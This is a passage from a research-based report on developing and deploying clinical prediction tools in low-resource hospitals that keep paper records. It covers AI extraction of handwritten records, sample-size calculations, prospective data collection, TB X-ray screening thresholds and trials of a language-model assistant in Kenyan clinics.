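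The medicine list was tested differently from the maternity forms, so its lower scores can't be compared directly with the 85% for those forms. A near-miss in the medicine list counted as completely wrong. The models also had to name each drug's active ingredient, which Indian prescriptions rarely state, so they had to know what each brand contains. Each model averaged between 0.7 and 1 serious fabrications per prescription, and most of these gave the wrong ingredient for a medicine that was on the prescription. A national list of brands and their ingredients could prevent many of these errors, because the model would only have to read the brand name.

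Misreading a dose can also lead a model to substitute the wrong drug. Jacobs, Beca and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of handwriting recognition by large language models (LLMs)*, asked 33 pharmacists and pharmacy technicians at a Dutch hospital to copy out lists of ten medicines. GPT-4.1 read the lists well, with a median score of 38.5 out of 40. But it sometimes misread the dose of ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic, as 30 mg instead of 500 mg. Ciprofloxacin doesn't come in 30 mg tablets, so the model changed the drug to gliclazide, which treats diabetes. Because 30 mg is a plausible dose of gliclazide, an automatic check for impossible doses would have missed the error.

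GPT-4.1 also made mistakes with instructions, misreading the dose or frequency in 3% of simple entries but in 35% of those that said to take the medicine "as needed". The documents were fairly easy to read, since pharmacy staff had copied them without a queue of patients waiting.

### How errors add up

An accuracy of 95.66% per handwritten field sounds high, but a record has many fields. If a risk score uses ten of them and errors occur independently, the chance that all ten are right is

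0.9566¹⁰ = 0.64.

About a third of patients would therefore have at least one wrong value. If errors cluster on messy pages, as they probably do, more than 64% of records would be entirely correct. Accuracy is higher for checkboxes. At 99% accuracy per field, 67% of pages with 40 checkboxes would have no errors, the same share of sampled pages that needed no correction in the Kenyan study.

If a program misreads a temperature of 38.6 as 386, a simple rule can reject the value, but a misreading of 36.6 looks normal and hides the fever. A few such errors among thousands of training cases would slightly weaken the link between fever and death that a model learns. Checking matters more for the data entered when the tool is used to assess the two-year-old, because the same error there could change her risk estimate.

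Errors in outcome labels do the most harm when the outcome is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 children die, and a program reads the "died" box correctly 99% of the time, whether or not it is ticked. The program would record nearly all of the 20 real deaths, but it would also record about 10 of the 980 survivors as dead, so about a third of the deaths in the dataset would be false. A person could remove these false deaths by checking only the 30 or so pages the program recorded as deaths.

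Hsu and colleagues tested a way to decide which pages people should check. They had two models extract memory test scores from scanned pages, accepted a page if the models agreed on everything, and left the rest for staff to check. The models agreed on 64% of pages, and the accepted pages were 97.5% accurate on average, compared with 88% for the best model alone. The agreement rate was partly due to pages that contained none of the tests, on which the models nearly always agreed. On pages with scores to extract, they agreed 57% of the time. Both models came from OpenAI, so they may sometimes make the same mistake, and nobody would check those pages.

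For 10,000 forms, Hsu and colleagues estimate that this method would cut staff time from 74 hours to 27 and the total cost from $1,480 to $722. They assume an American wage of $20.05 an hour. Their figures imply that the software costs about $187, so typing everything by hand would be cheaper if staff earned less than about $4 an hour. A hospital in Malawi might still choose the software because it has too few clerks, but it should not expect the same savings.

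### What no software can recover

All these accuracy figures apply only to pages that could be found. *Pattern and Distribution of Colorectal Cancer in Tanzania* describes a search for the files of bowel cancer patients at a national hospital between 2005 and 2015. The hospital's computer listed 704 records, but staff found only 366 files. The researchers discarded 59 of these because of errors, unconfirmed diagnoses or missing information, which left 44% of the original list. Most of the missing files had gone with patients to a second hospital and stayed there. A model trained on the remaining files would learn mainly from patients who were not referred, whose cancers may have been quite different from those of referred patients.

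Older files are sometimes easier to find. *Effective Coverage for Antiretroviral Therapy in a Ugandan District* found 973 of the 1,171 HIV treatment files expected from the registers, or 83%. Fewer than 60% were present at two health centres, which also kept fewer of their patients in care. *Visceral Leishmaniasis Relapse in Southern Sudan (1999–2007)* had records for 78% of 12,924 treatments for this parasitic disease. Looters had attacked two of the treatment centres, and other records were lost on the way from remote sites.

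Recent files are easier to find but may still be incomplete. *Level of Partograph completion and healthcare workers’ perspectives on its use* reviewed 355 files from the labour wards at Mulago hospital in Uganda. The records team found every file requested, but 79% of the labour charts lacked the mother's age. *An examination of inpatient medical record keeping in the Orthopaedic Department* (Hollis and Ebbs, 2016) found that only 8% of 155 sets of notes at a large Tanzanian hospital had all ten sections complete. Even on the new Kenyan forms, clinicians filled in only 50–80% of the fields for vital signs and treatments.

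A blank is also ambiguous. An empty "convulsions" box could mean that the child had none, or that nobody asked. Forms with separate "yes" and "no" boxes remove this doubt, but only for future patients. A multimodal model that fills the blank with a guess makes the problem worse.

The last problem is linking pages that belong to the same person. *Opportunities and challenges in conducting secondary analysis of HIV programmes* reports that registers for different services were not linked, and that researchers in Mozambique and Côte d'Ivoire struggled to find charts in overflowing cabinets. Scanning would not link these records. A child admitted twice under two numbers would still look like two children who never returned, which would mislead a model that predicts readmission. A model that predicts death during a single stay would be much less affected, because it needs only one file per admission.

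### Where the images go

Once paper records are scanned into a database, a single theft can expose thousands of patients instead of one. The best multimodal models also run on their developers' computers, so a hospital that uses them must send images of its records to an outside company, often in another country.

Hsu and colleagues sent their pages to OpenAI models through a Microsoft service that complies with HIPAA, the American health privacy law, so they did not have to remove patients' names. It was the only compliant service available to them, and they could not test models from other companies. In the South African and Indian studies, staff removed identifying details before any model processed the pages. The accuracy scores do not reflect the time this took. A hospital that had to cover the names on 10,000 pages by hand could lose much of the time the software saved.

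A fixed form makes it easier to remove patients' names. If the name always appears in the same panel, a program on the hospital's own computer could cut off that panel and replace it with a code before sending the rest of the page. The hospital would keep the list matching codes to patients, so it could still connect each child's pages. Any names clinicians had written elsewhere on the page would remain visible.

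Outside services can also disappear. *The American Medical Directory Panel* (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract physicians' details from directories published in 1912 and 1921. Google withdrew the model in June 2026, so nobody can repeat the extraction with the same version. This is a nuisance for a historian, but a hospital would have to test a replacement model before trusting it, and might find that records extracted before and after the change contained different kinds of errors.

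A hospital can avoid both problems by running a model on its own computer. *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives* (Neveditsin, Lingras and colleagues, 2025) tested three models small enough for this on phone photographs of 60 pregnancy ultrasound reports from India. The models reproduced 93–95% of the numbers correctly, compared with 76% for Tesseract, a widely used older program. Two of the three would run on a single desktop computer whose graphics card has about 20 gigabytes of memory.

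But those reports were printed. On handwritten South African maternity forms, the best of the small models that Pather and colleagues ran themselves got only 34% of the filled-in fields right, even though the test used made-up forms that were neater than the real ones. For handwriting, a hospital that wants to keep its images in the building is better off redesigning its forms and training a small program to read them, as in Kenya. This gives it data on new patients, but the old files stay on paper unless staff type them in.

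## Whether a new, purpose-collected dataset can replace an archive

A hospital that can't recover its old files can still collect data on new patients according to a plan fixed in advance, which researchers call prospective collection. It then has to wait for the outcomes, as it would with a newly installed EHR.

### How prospective collection works

Suppose the two-year-old's hospital wants its own model to predict which children will die during their stay. The developers choose a few predictors that a nurse can measure in any child, such as temperature, breathing rate and whether the child can drink. They train the staff so that two nurses counting the same child's breaths get similar numbers. They also define the outcome before enrolling any children. Death before discharge is easy to record, but recording death within 30 days requires telephoning families. Staff then examine each eligible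 child, assign a study number and add the outcome later.

Collecting a new dataset avoids several problems with archives. Because staff take the same measurements in every child, the model can't learn from doctors' decisions about whom to test. The children come from the hospital where staff will use the tool. The data collection form can also include questions for the mother about past illnesses, so the model learns from the kind of answers it will get in use.

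The main cost is staff time, since somebody has to examine the children, check the data and call the families. A short study may also miss the malaria season, or the months when most chest infections occur. The data go out of date as care improves. Unlike an EHR archive, which grows as staff do their normal work, a research dataset stops growing when the money runs out.

### One nurse and 1,132 children in Nairobi

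*Derivation and internal validation of a data-driven prediction model* (Mawji, Akech and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of this kind at Mbagathi County Referral Hospital in Nairobi. The children's outpatient department there sees over 20,000 patients a year and usually has a single nurse doing triage. The researchers wanted a tool that health workers with little training could use to pick out the sickest children.

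The researchers hired one study nurse, who worked on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. between January and June 2018. The nurse examined children aged two months to five years who came with an acute illness, and entered up to 54 items about each child into a tablet with an oxygen sensor attached. A hospital clinician who couldn't see these data then decided whether to admit the child. The outcome was an admission of at least 24 hours. Two weeks later, the researchers telephoned the families of children who had gone home.

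The nurse enrolled 1,132 of the 10,621 children who came to the department in those six months. The researchers excluded 23, mostly because the outcome was missing. Clinicians had admitted 138 of the remaining 1,109. No item was missing for more than about 3% of children, whereas clinicians filling in the Kenyan newborn forms during their normal work left far more gaps.

The researchers repeatedly dropped the weakest predictors and used clinical judgement to settle on the final eight: weight, arm circumference, temperature, pulse, blood oxygen, and whether the child was lethargic, had difficulty breathing or could not drink. The model had an AUROC of 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.82 to 0.94. Two cut-offs divided the children into three groups.

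| Triage group | Predicted risk of admission | Children | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-urgent | 5% or less | 519 | 11 |
| Priority | Between 5% and 25% | 418 | 48 |
| Emergency | 25% or more | 172 | 79 |

A nurse using the model could let nearly half the children wait, though 11 of those needed a bed.

Mawji and colleagues consider the choice of outcome a significant weakness. As in Hong and colleagues' study of admissions, the model partly predicts clinicians' opinions. Death would be a better outcome to predict, but only six children died, two of them after going home. At that rate, the nurse would have had to enrol more than 9,000 children to record 50 deaths. The telephone calls provided some reassurance about the clinicians' decisions. Of the 971 children sent home, 24 later entered a hospital or health centre. An archive at Mbagathi might have missed some of them, because families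 could go to other facilities.

The oxygen readings show that a careful plan doesn't guarantee good measurements. The sensor's signal was poor in half the children. Staff also treated emergencies first, so the nurse examined 86% of the admitted children after emergency treatment had begun. If that treatment included oxygen, some very ill children would have had normal readings. In the final equation, low oxygen slightly lowers a child's predicted risk, which makes no medical sense. The equation also includes difficulty breathing, and the weight given to it may include some of the effect of low oxygen. This study therefore doesn't show that a hospital can do without an oxygen sensor.

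The published equation also seems to give the wrong unit for arm circumference. With centimetres, as stated, the equation gives a typical child with no fever and none of the three symptoms a risk of about 20%, yet nearly half the children in the study had a predicted risk of 5% or less. With millimetres, it gives the same child a risk below 1%, which is much more plausible. Anyone planning to use the equation would need to confirm the unit with the researchers.

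The AUROC of 0.88 comes from the same children whose data the researchers used to build the model. Some of the team then collected new data in Jinja, Uganda, for the nine-predictor score described in Mawji, Li and colleagues (2022), *Smart triage*. Kigo and colleagues later tested that score at Mbagathi and another Kenyan hospital.

### How many patients a new model needs

A model trained on too few patients learns from coincidences, which is called overfitting. If three of the five children who died happened to be wearing red, a model given clothing colour as an input would predict a higher risk of death for children in red. When an overfitted model is used on new patients, its high risk predictions are too high and its low ones are too low.

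An old rule of thumb asks for at least 10 patients with the outcome for each predictor. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, replace it with a formula:

n = p / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

- n is the number of patients needed, including those without the outcome.
- p is the number of predictor parameters, which are the numbers the model has to estimate. A yes-or-no question counts as one, and a question with three possible answers counts as two. Every predictor that the researchers try counts, even if they later drop it.
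- S is the shrinkage factor, by which the developers would have to multiply the predictors' effects to correct for overfitting. Riley and colleagues recommend aiming for at least 0.9, which means a correction of no more than 10%.
- R² (the Cox-Snell R²) measures how much of the variation in outcomes the model is likely to explain in new patients.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The formula comes from estimating how much of a model's improvement is due to chance. The likelihood ratio statistic measures how much better the model fits the data than giving every patient the average risk. Ten useless predictors would raise this statistic by about 10 by chance. If a model with ten predictors scores 100, chance accounts for about a tenth of the improvement, and S is 1 − 10/100 = 0.9. The score grows with the number of patients, so the formula gives the number needed to reach 100.

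Before collecting data, nobody knows R², so the developers have to estimate it. For a yes-or-no outcome, its maximum depends on how common the outcome is. If φ is the proportion of patients with the outcome, the maximum is

1 − exp(2 × (φ ln φ + (1 − φ) ln(1 − φ))).

If 5% of children die, this gives 0.328. When there is no earlier study to go by, Riley and colleagues suggest assuming 15% of the maximum, which here is 0.0492. For ten predictor parameters and S = 0.9, the formula then gives

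n = 10 / ((0.9 − 1) × ln(1 − 0.0492/0.9)) ≈ 1,781 patients.

Of about 1,800 children enrolled, about 89 would die. A hospital that admits 100 children a week would need 18 weeks to enroll that many, if staff enrolled every child, including at night and at weekends. The Nairobi nurse enrolled about 44 children a week and would have needed 41 weeks.

The next table repeats the calculation for other outcome rates. The figure for a 20% rate matches the 898 patients reported in *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*.

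| Patients with the outcome | Patients needed | Expected number with the outcome | Weeks at 100 admissions a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 898 | 180 | 9 |
| 5% | 1,781 | 89 | 18 |
| 2% | 3,320 | 66 | 34 |
| 1% | 5,613 | 56 | 57 |

These weeks cover enrolment only. For long-term outcomes, the hospital would also have to follow patients for years and keep in touch with them throughout. A new dataset is therefore a realistic substitute for an archive when the outcome is fairly common and comes soon, but an archive is much harder to replace when the outcome is rare or distant.

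Each extra question also increases the number of patients the formula requires. At a 5% death rate, each additional parameter requires about 178 more patients, or nearly two more weeks of data collection. That might well be worthwhile for asking the mother whether her child was born early, but probably not for asking 40 questions in case some of them turn out to be useful. *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2020) gives an example for predicting pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, that requires 5,249 women with 30 parameters and 3,500 with 20.

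By this standard, the Nairobi study was small. Trying 54 predictors with an admission rate of 12% would require about 5,900 children if R² were 15% of its maximum. The model ranked children well, so its R² was probably higher and the required number lower. But the study still had fewer than three admissions for each predictor tried, so I expect its AUROC to be somewhat below 0.88 in new children.

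### Why the formula gives only a minimum

Riley and colleagues set two further conditions. The first limits how much better the model appears to fit the patients it was trained on than it fits new ones, and the example of 1,781 children meets it. The second requires the study to estimate the overall death rate to within 5 percentage points. That takes only 73 children, but the margin is much too wide when the rate is 5%. Estimating the rate to within one percentage point takes 1,825 children, slightly more than the main formula requires.

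The required sample size also depends heavily on the assumed R². Vital signs can predict death in the next two days much better than most predictors can predict their outcomes. For cases like this, Riley and colleagues suggest assuming an R² of half the maximum instead of 15% of it. With that assumption, 554 children would meet all the conditions, but only about 28 of them would die. If a hospital planned for 554 and its predictors were weaker than expected, its model would be overfitted, so the larger sample size based on 15% is safer.

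Even with a good guess, the formula gives a sample size that produces a good enough model only on average. If 100 similar hospitals each collected data from 1,781 patients, some would get a worse model by chance. Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, recommend a stricter target, such as a sample large enough for 80% of those hospitals to get a good model. Their software estimates the required sample size by creating many artificial datasets, training a model on each and checking how much the results vary. Models that change a lot when the data change a little, such as deep neural networks, need more patients to meet this target.

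All these figures are for regression, a simple method that adds up the predictors' effects. More flexible methods can find complicated patterns, but they can also mistake more coincidences for patterns. Riley, Ensor and colleagues warn that such methods may need more than ten times as many outcomes per predictor as regression. In the example of 1,781 children, that would mean about 890 deaths and more than three years of admissions. In *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which random forests, which combine many decision trees, needed more than 20 times as many. They argue that better data would usually improve a model more than a more complicated method would. A hospital that can pay for one extra nurse but cannot spend three years collecting data should follow that advice and use regression.

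A hospital with even less time could collect data to adjust a borrowed model. If it keeps the model's predictors and multiplies all their effects by one number, it has to estimate only that number and the overall risk. By the formula, estimating the multiplier takes about 180 patients at a 5% death rate. The overall risk is harder to estimate because only about nine of those patients would die, but staff may be able to get it from the ward register.

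### Deaths after discharge in Tanzania and Liberia

Prospective collection is especially useful for studying deaths after discharge, which hospital records often omit. *Machine learning approaches to identify neonates and young children at risk* (Kisenge, Florin and colleagues, 2025) used data on 2,310 newborns and 1,933 young children from two large hospitals, one in Dar es Salaam and one in Monrovia. Researchers enrolled the children around the time of discharge and checked whether they were alive 60 days later. By then, 71 newborns (3.1%) and 67 young children (3.5%) had died.

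The best models had AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.99, using six predictors for newborns and five for young children. Leaving hospital against medical advice predicted death in both groups. Low birth weight and having needed oxygen were also predictors for newborns, as were pallor and chronic illness for young children. Staff know all of these by the time a child goes home, so a clinic could use the models without an archive.

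The accuracy is surprisingly high. Earlier tools for the same purpose used regression and ranked children only fairly well. If R² were 15% of its maximum, 2,310 newborns would be enough for a regression with about nine parameters. Kisenge and colleagues collected social, demographic and clinical information and body measurements, so they probably tried more than nine, and they used flexible methods. If the models really are this accurate, R² is far above 15% of its maximum and the sample may have been large enough. But overfitting can also produce scores this high. Kisenge and colleagues call for tests on other patients, and a hospital should wait for the results before relying on the models.

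Families may also leave against medical advice for different reasons in different places. If families in one city mostly leave because they can't pay, and those in another because they think the child is dying, the same predictor would indicate a different risk in each city.

### What researchers have built so far

*Machine learning for predicting clinical outcomes of hospitalised children* (Nkhono, van Lieshout and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies from low- and middle-income countries, published between 2017 and 2024. Fifteen were from Asia, ten from sub-Saharan Africa and one from both. Half of the models combined simpler models, as random forests do. Predicting death was the most common purpose. The median AUROC was 0.81.

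Most of the studies used existing data for their models. Sixteen of the 26 (62%) were retrospective, eight were prospective and two combined the approaches. Some of the retrospective studies did not need an EHR, because they used paper forms that staff had digitised or reused data from earlier research.

The median sample was 1,291 children, fewer than the 1,781 in the example above. The eight prospective studies had a median of only 217 children, compared with about 2,200 in the retrospective ones. One prospective study tried to predict deaths in a Tanzanian newborn unit using data from 165 babies. Prospective collection may produce cleaner data, but researchers have often stopped long before they had enough.

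Few of the models are close to use. Nkhono and colleagues rated them on a nine-level scale, from identifying a clinical problem to routine use. They placed 21 of the 26 (81%) at levels 3 and 4, which cover building and refining a prototype. Three had reached level 5, which requires testing on other realistic data, and the other two had reached level 6, which requires testing in real time. Seventeen studies reported problems with data, such as missing values or too few patients. Nkhono and colleagues want more prospective data collection, but they question whether machine learning does better than ordinary statistics for these tasks.

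In *Prediction of hospitalisation in young children with pneumonia in Malawi*, Staunton, Makrooni and colleagues (2026) studied children seen in primary care rather than on hospital wards, and set out to predict which of them would enter hospital within seven days. That outcome includes children whom the clinic first sent home and who were later admitted, so it depends less on a single clinician's decision than the Nairobi outcome did.

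Another recent study suggests that a purpose-built dataset can sometimes answer questions its designers did not have in mind. In *Prognosis of clinical pneumonia in undernourished children in rural Gambia*, Isa, Carelus and colleagues (2026) wanted simple rules for identifying the undernourished children whom pneumonia was most likely to harm. They did not need to enrol new children, because they could use part of a larger prospective study that was designed to find biomarkers (measurable signs of disease in the body) but had also recorded the information they needed.

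### Pooled and synthetic data

Hospitals can reach the necessary number of patients sooner by pooling their data. Ten hospitals that each admit 20 children a week would reach 1,781 in about nine weeks, whereas one alone would need 89 weeks. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* points out that pooling also gives researchers access to a broader population. A model trained on children from ten hospitals is less likely to learn patterns that reflect only one hospital's practices.

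Diallo, Shahid and colleagues (2023) used data pooled in this way in *Characterising paediatric mortality during and after acute illness*. They studied deaths among 3,101 children under two who were enrolled on admission to nine hospitals in Africa and South Asia, covering the 30 days after admission and the 180 days after discharge. The review by Nkhono and colleagues gives the model's AUROC as 0.83. That is lower than in the Tanzanian and Liberian study, but it is harder to make a model work for children in nine hospitals.

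Pooling only works if the hospitals measure the same things in the same way, so they must agree on the form and the training before they start. A small hospital can also have too little influence on the result. In the British and Vietnamese data that Yang and colleagues combined, Vietnam supplied so few of the patients that the shared cut-off was nearly useless there. Each hospital therefore needs outcome data from some of its own patients to check the predicted risks and correct them if necessary.

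Synthetic data are artificial patient records that a program generates by imitating real ones. They can help test software without exposing anyone's medical details, or help plan a study, as in Shamsutdinova and colleagues' method, but they are a poor substitute for missing patients. Suppose a hospital has records of 20 children who died, 15 of them girls. A program that imitates those records could produce 2,000 deaths, of which about 1,500 would be girls. A model trained on them would link being a girl to a much higher risk of death, and the large number of records would make a coincidence look like strong evidence. The program could add real information if it had also learned from patients elsewhere, but the hospital would then in effect be borrowing data from hospitals that differ from it. It would still need data from real local children to check the model's predictions.

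## Whether a tool can run where notes are kept on paper

A hospital that has borrowed or built a model must still give it information about each patient. Where staff write on paper, someone must digitize that information every time they use the tool, unless the tool itself is on paper. Some tools need far more digitized information than others.

| Tool | What must be digital at the moment of use | Equipment |
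|---|---|---|
| Score added up on paper | Nothing | A printed card |
| Phone app | A few typed values, such as temperature | A charged phone |
| Image or sound reader | One X-ray, photograph or recording | A camera, microphone or X-ray machine, and a computer or phone |
| Language-model assistant | A typed or dictated note about the visit | A device and usually an internet connection |
| Continuous predictor | Vital signs and test results, updated throughout the stay | Connected monitors or an EHR, with power and a network all day |

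Only the continuous predictor depends on a hospital-wide electronic system. The other tools can work without the patient's earlier records, and a nurse can add whatever the patient remembers.

### Scores on paper and on a phone

Regression models are easy to put on paper because a nurse only has to add up points. Suppose a model for feverish children gives a 1% risk of death to a child with no warning signs. Being unable to drink adds 1.6 to the logarithm of the odds, low blood oxygen adds 1.1 and fast breathing adds 0.5. Dividing these numbers by 0.5 and rounding gives 3, 2 and 1 points. A two-year-old with all three signs scores 6 points, which the nurse looks up on a printed card to find a risk of 17%. The exact model would give 20%, so the rounding is unlikely to change which child the nurse sees first.

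Doctors Without Borders' *WHO algorithms could double number of children treated for TB* reports that the World Health Organization's simple decision rules for diagnosing tuberculosis in children can nearly double the number who start treatment. Whether this improves children's health depends on how many of the additional children have the disease.

A phone app avoids both the rounding and the mental arithmetic. For the Nairobi triage score, a nurse would type in eight values, and the phone could calculate the risk without an internet connection. Unlike a card, the app could also catch errors in units, such as an arm circumference entered as 14 millimetres instead of 14 centimetres. If the hospital later recalibrates the model, it has to update every phone or reprint every card.

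### Reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Developers train neural networks to read chest X-rays using images from people with and without tuberculosis. The software gives each new X-ray a score, from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100 depending on the product. Staff ask everyone who scores above a chosen threshold for a sputum sample, which a laboratory tests for tuberculosis bacteria, usually with a molecular test called Xpert.

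Since 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) has accepted such software as a replacement for human readers when screening people aged 15 and over, a conditional recommendation based on low-certainty evidence. The evidence came from three independent evaluations of three products, according to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*. WHO approved six products in June 2025, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO still doesn't recommend the software for children under 15, so the district hospital could not use it for the two-year-old. Anyone who screens positive needs a confirmatory test before starting treatment.

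In one of the largest recent evaluations, *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) used a product called qXR to screen 52,835 people around Kampala, Uganda, whether or not they felt ill. Staff took the X-rays with portable machines in tents near health facilities, markets and transport hubs. qXR's AUROC was 0.92.

The manufacturer recommends a threshold of 0.5, but Sung and colleagues also tried 0.1. The last two columns of the table show what their results would mean for 10,000 people if 100 of them had tuberculosis.

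| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sputum tests needed | Cases found, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79.1% | 94.8% | About 590 | 79 |
| 0.1 | 89.9% | 83.6% | About 1,710 | 90 |

The lower threshold finds 11 more people with tuberculosis but takes about 1,120 more tests, or roughly 100 for each extra case. A programme with plenty of test cartridges might accept that, but one with few would probably do better screening more people at the higher threshold.

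The sensitivities are less certain than they look because the researchers didn't request sputum samples from people who scored below 0.1. They assumed that 0.1% of this group would have tested positive. If the true figure was 0.3%, the AUROC would be 0.83, and even the lower threshold would find only 74.5% of cases.

Many hospitals still print X-rays on film, which most AI tools for reading X-rays can't read. One approved product, Genki, can read a photograph of the film. In *Bridging the analog divide*, Codlin, Dao and colleagues (2026) tested this with X-rays from 1,466 adults in Ho Chi Minh City. They printed the images on film and photographed the films with a mobile phone. The AUROC was 0.92 for the photographs and 0.94 for the original files, a difference that could be due to chance.

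Photographs produced more false alarms than the original files. At a sensitivity of 91.4%, specificity was 89.3% with the original files and 81.1% with photographs, so about 77% more healthy people would need a sputum test. But even with photographs, the software did better than ten clinicians who read the same X-rays. The clinicians found 79.0% of cases with a specificity of 84.8%. At almost the same sensitivity, the software had a specificity of 92.1% with photographs.

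Codlin and colleagues took their photographs in a darkened room, using a light box and a tripod. A nurse photographing a film held up to a window might get worse results. Only 58 people in the study had tuberculosis. People whose X-rays were classified as normal by both a radiologist and another program had no sputum test, so the study could have missed cases that are hard to detect on an X-ray.

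### Why each site needs its own threshold

A score does not give the chance that someone has tuberculosis. In Uganda, of the people who scored between 0.4 and 0.59 and had a sputum test, only 2.5% were positive. The same score can also correspond to different chances in different groups. The chance of a positive test reached 2% at a score of 0.47 in men under 40, but only at 0.89 in women aged 40 and over. Women had tuberculosis less often than men, and older people had more lung abnormalities, probably from other conditions.

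Staff could ask each person's age and sex and use a separate threshold for each group, but this raised sensitivity only from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity.

Differences between places can be larger. About 7% of the people screened in Uganda said they had HIV, and 1% had a history of tuberculosis. The figures were 37% and 24% in *Evaluating InferVision’s Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia* (Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues, 2025). HIV can change how tuberculosis looks on an X-ray, and an earlier infection can leave scars that resemble a new one. A threshold that works in Kampala may therefore miss too many cases in Lusaka or send too many people for testing.

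The laboratory also limits the choice of threshold. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how a screening project in a crowded district of Manila chose one. Médecins Sans Frontières (Doctors Without Borders) ran the project from a truck with an X-ray machine. Before the project introduced the software, radiologists sent 224 of 641 people, or 35%, for a sputum test. The team ran the software on those 641 X-rays and ranked the scores, which go up to 100 in this product. The 224th highest score was 27.03, so a threshold of 27 would have sent about as many people for testing as the radiologists had.

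The team started with a slightly lower threshold of 25 to avoid missing cases. But the laboratory could take only 30 of these samples a day, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the team could send samples from at most about 35% of them. In the first two weeks the software selected 33 of 88 people, or 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later the team raised it to 32, and the software then selected 24.7% of people.

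This method needed X-rays from the previous five months and a count of referrals, but no archive of patients' medical records. A small programme could copy it. Its weakness is that it can send as many people for testing as the radiologists did and still choose the wrong ones. People who scored below the threshold and had no symptoms generally weren't tested, so the project couldn't tell how many cases it missed. The share of screened people found to have tuberculosis fell from 4.9% to 4.2% after the last change. The higher threshold may have missed some cases, or fewer of the people who came may have had the disease.

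The software also needs local support. Carnimeo, in *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding*, reports that staff in Manila found it sped up screening but required training and technical help. Some people in the community doubted it was reliable.

### A language model inside an electronic record

A language-model assistant needs more input than a tool that reads X-rays because somebody has to describe the patient in words. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi that has used an EHR since 2017. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship instead of a medical degree.

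Penda's assistant, AI Consult, runs inside the EHR and uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. When a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the EHR sends the model the notes so far, along with instructions that summarise local guidelines and give examples of serious and minor mistakes. The model returns a green, yellow or red signal, with an explanation and a suggested action. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert before they continue, but they can reject the advice.

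Penda adapted the assistant to Kenya by changing the written instructions, not by training the model on its own archive. A clinic without an archive could do the same.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had access read the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits and looked for errors. After the first month, which Penda used to introduce AI Consult, clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it, or one fewer for every 18 visits. They made 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer for every 14 visits.

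Doctors found these errors in the notes, and AI Consult also changed how clinicians wrote them. By the end of the study, a typical note had about 600 characters with AI Consult and 490 without, so some visits may have looked better because the clinician wrote down more. When two doctors rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

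Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinician did not have it. This difference could be due to chance, and Penda reached only about 39% of patients for this follow-up.

Having the software was not enough to change practice. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI Consult, a difference that could be due to chance. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so alerts came too late to change the prescription. Penda coached them to type during the visit and told them how often they left red alerts unresolved. A paper clinic that typed up its notes in the evening would have the same timing problem with every patient.

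### Whether Penda's patients did better

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether better notes and fewer errors lead to better health. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unexpected emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

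Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment changed the result partly because the two groups were distributed differently across the clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of those in the other group.

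The trial therefore found no clear benefit to patients, but it can't rule out a modest one. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

An expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits and rated diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher when clinicians had AI Consult. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%, which may help explain why the tool did not clearly improve patients' health.

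The model cost about $0.04 per patient, less than the roughly $0.15 the AI group saved on antibiotics. That comparison leaves out the devices, internet connections, technical support and EHR that the assistant depends on, which a clinic that keeps paper records would have to buy.

Both groups in the trial typed their notes into the same EHR, so the trial measured the effect of adding a language model to a clinic that was already digital. In a paper clinic, typing would itself be a change, which might make notes clearer but might also leave less time to examine patients. Agweyu and colleagues point out that heavy data entry limited the effect of older rule-based digital tools. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly. A public clinic with less supervision may have more errors to prevent, but the assistant may also be harder to run there.

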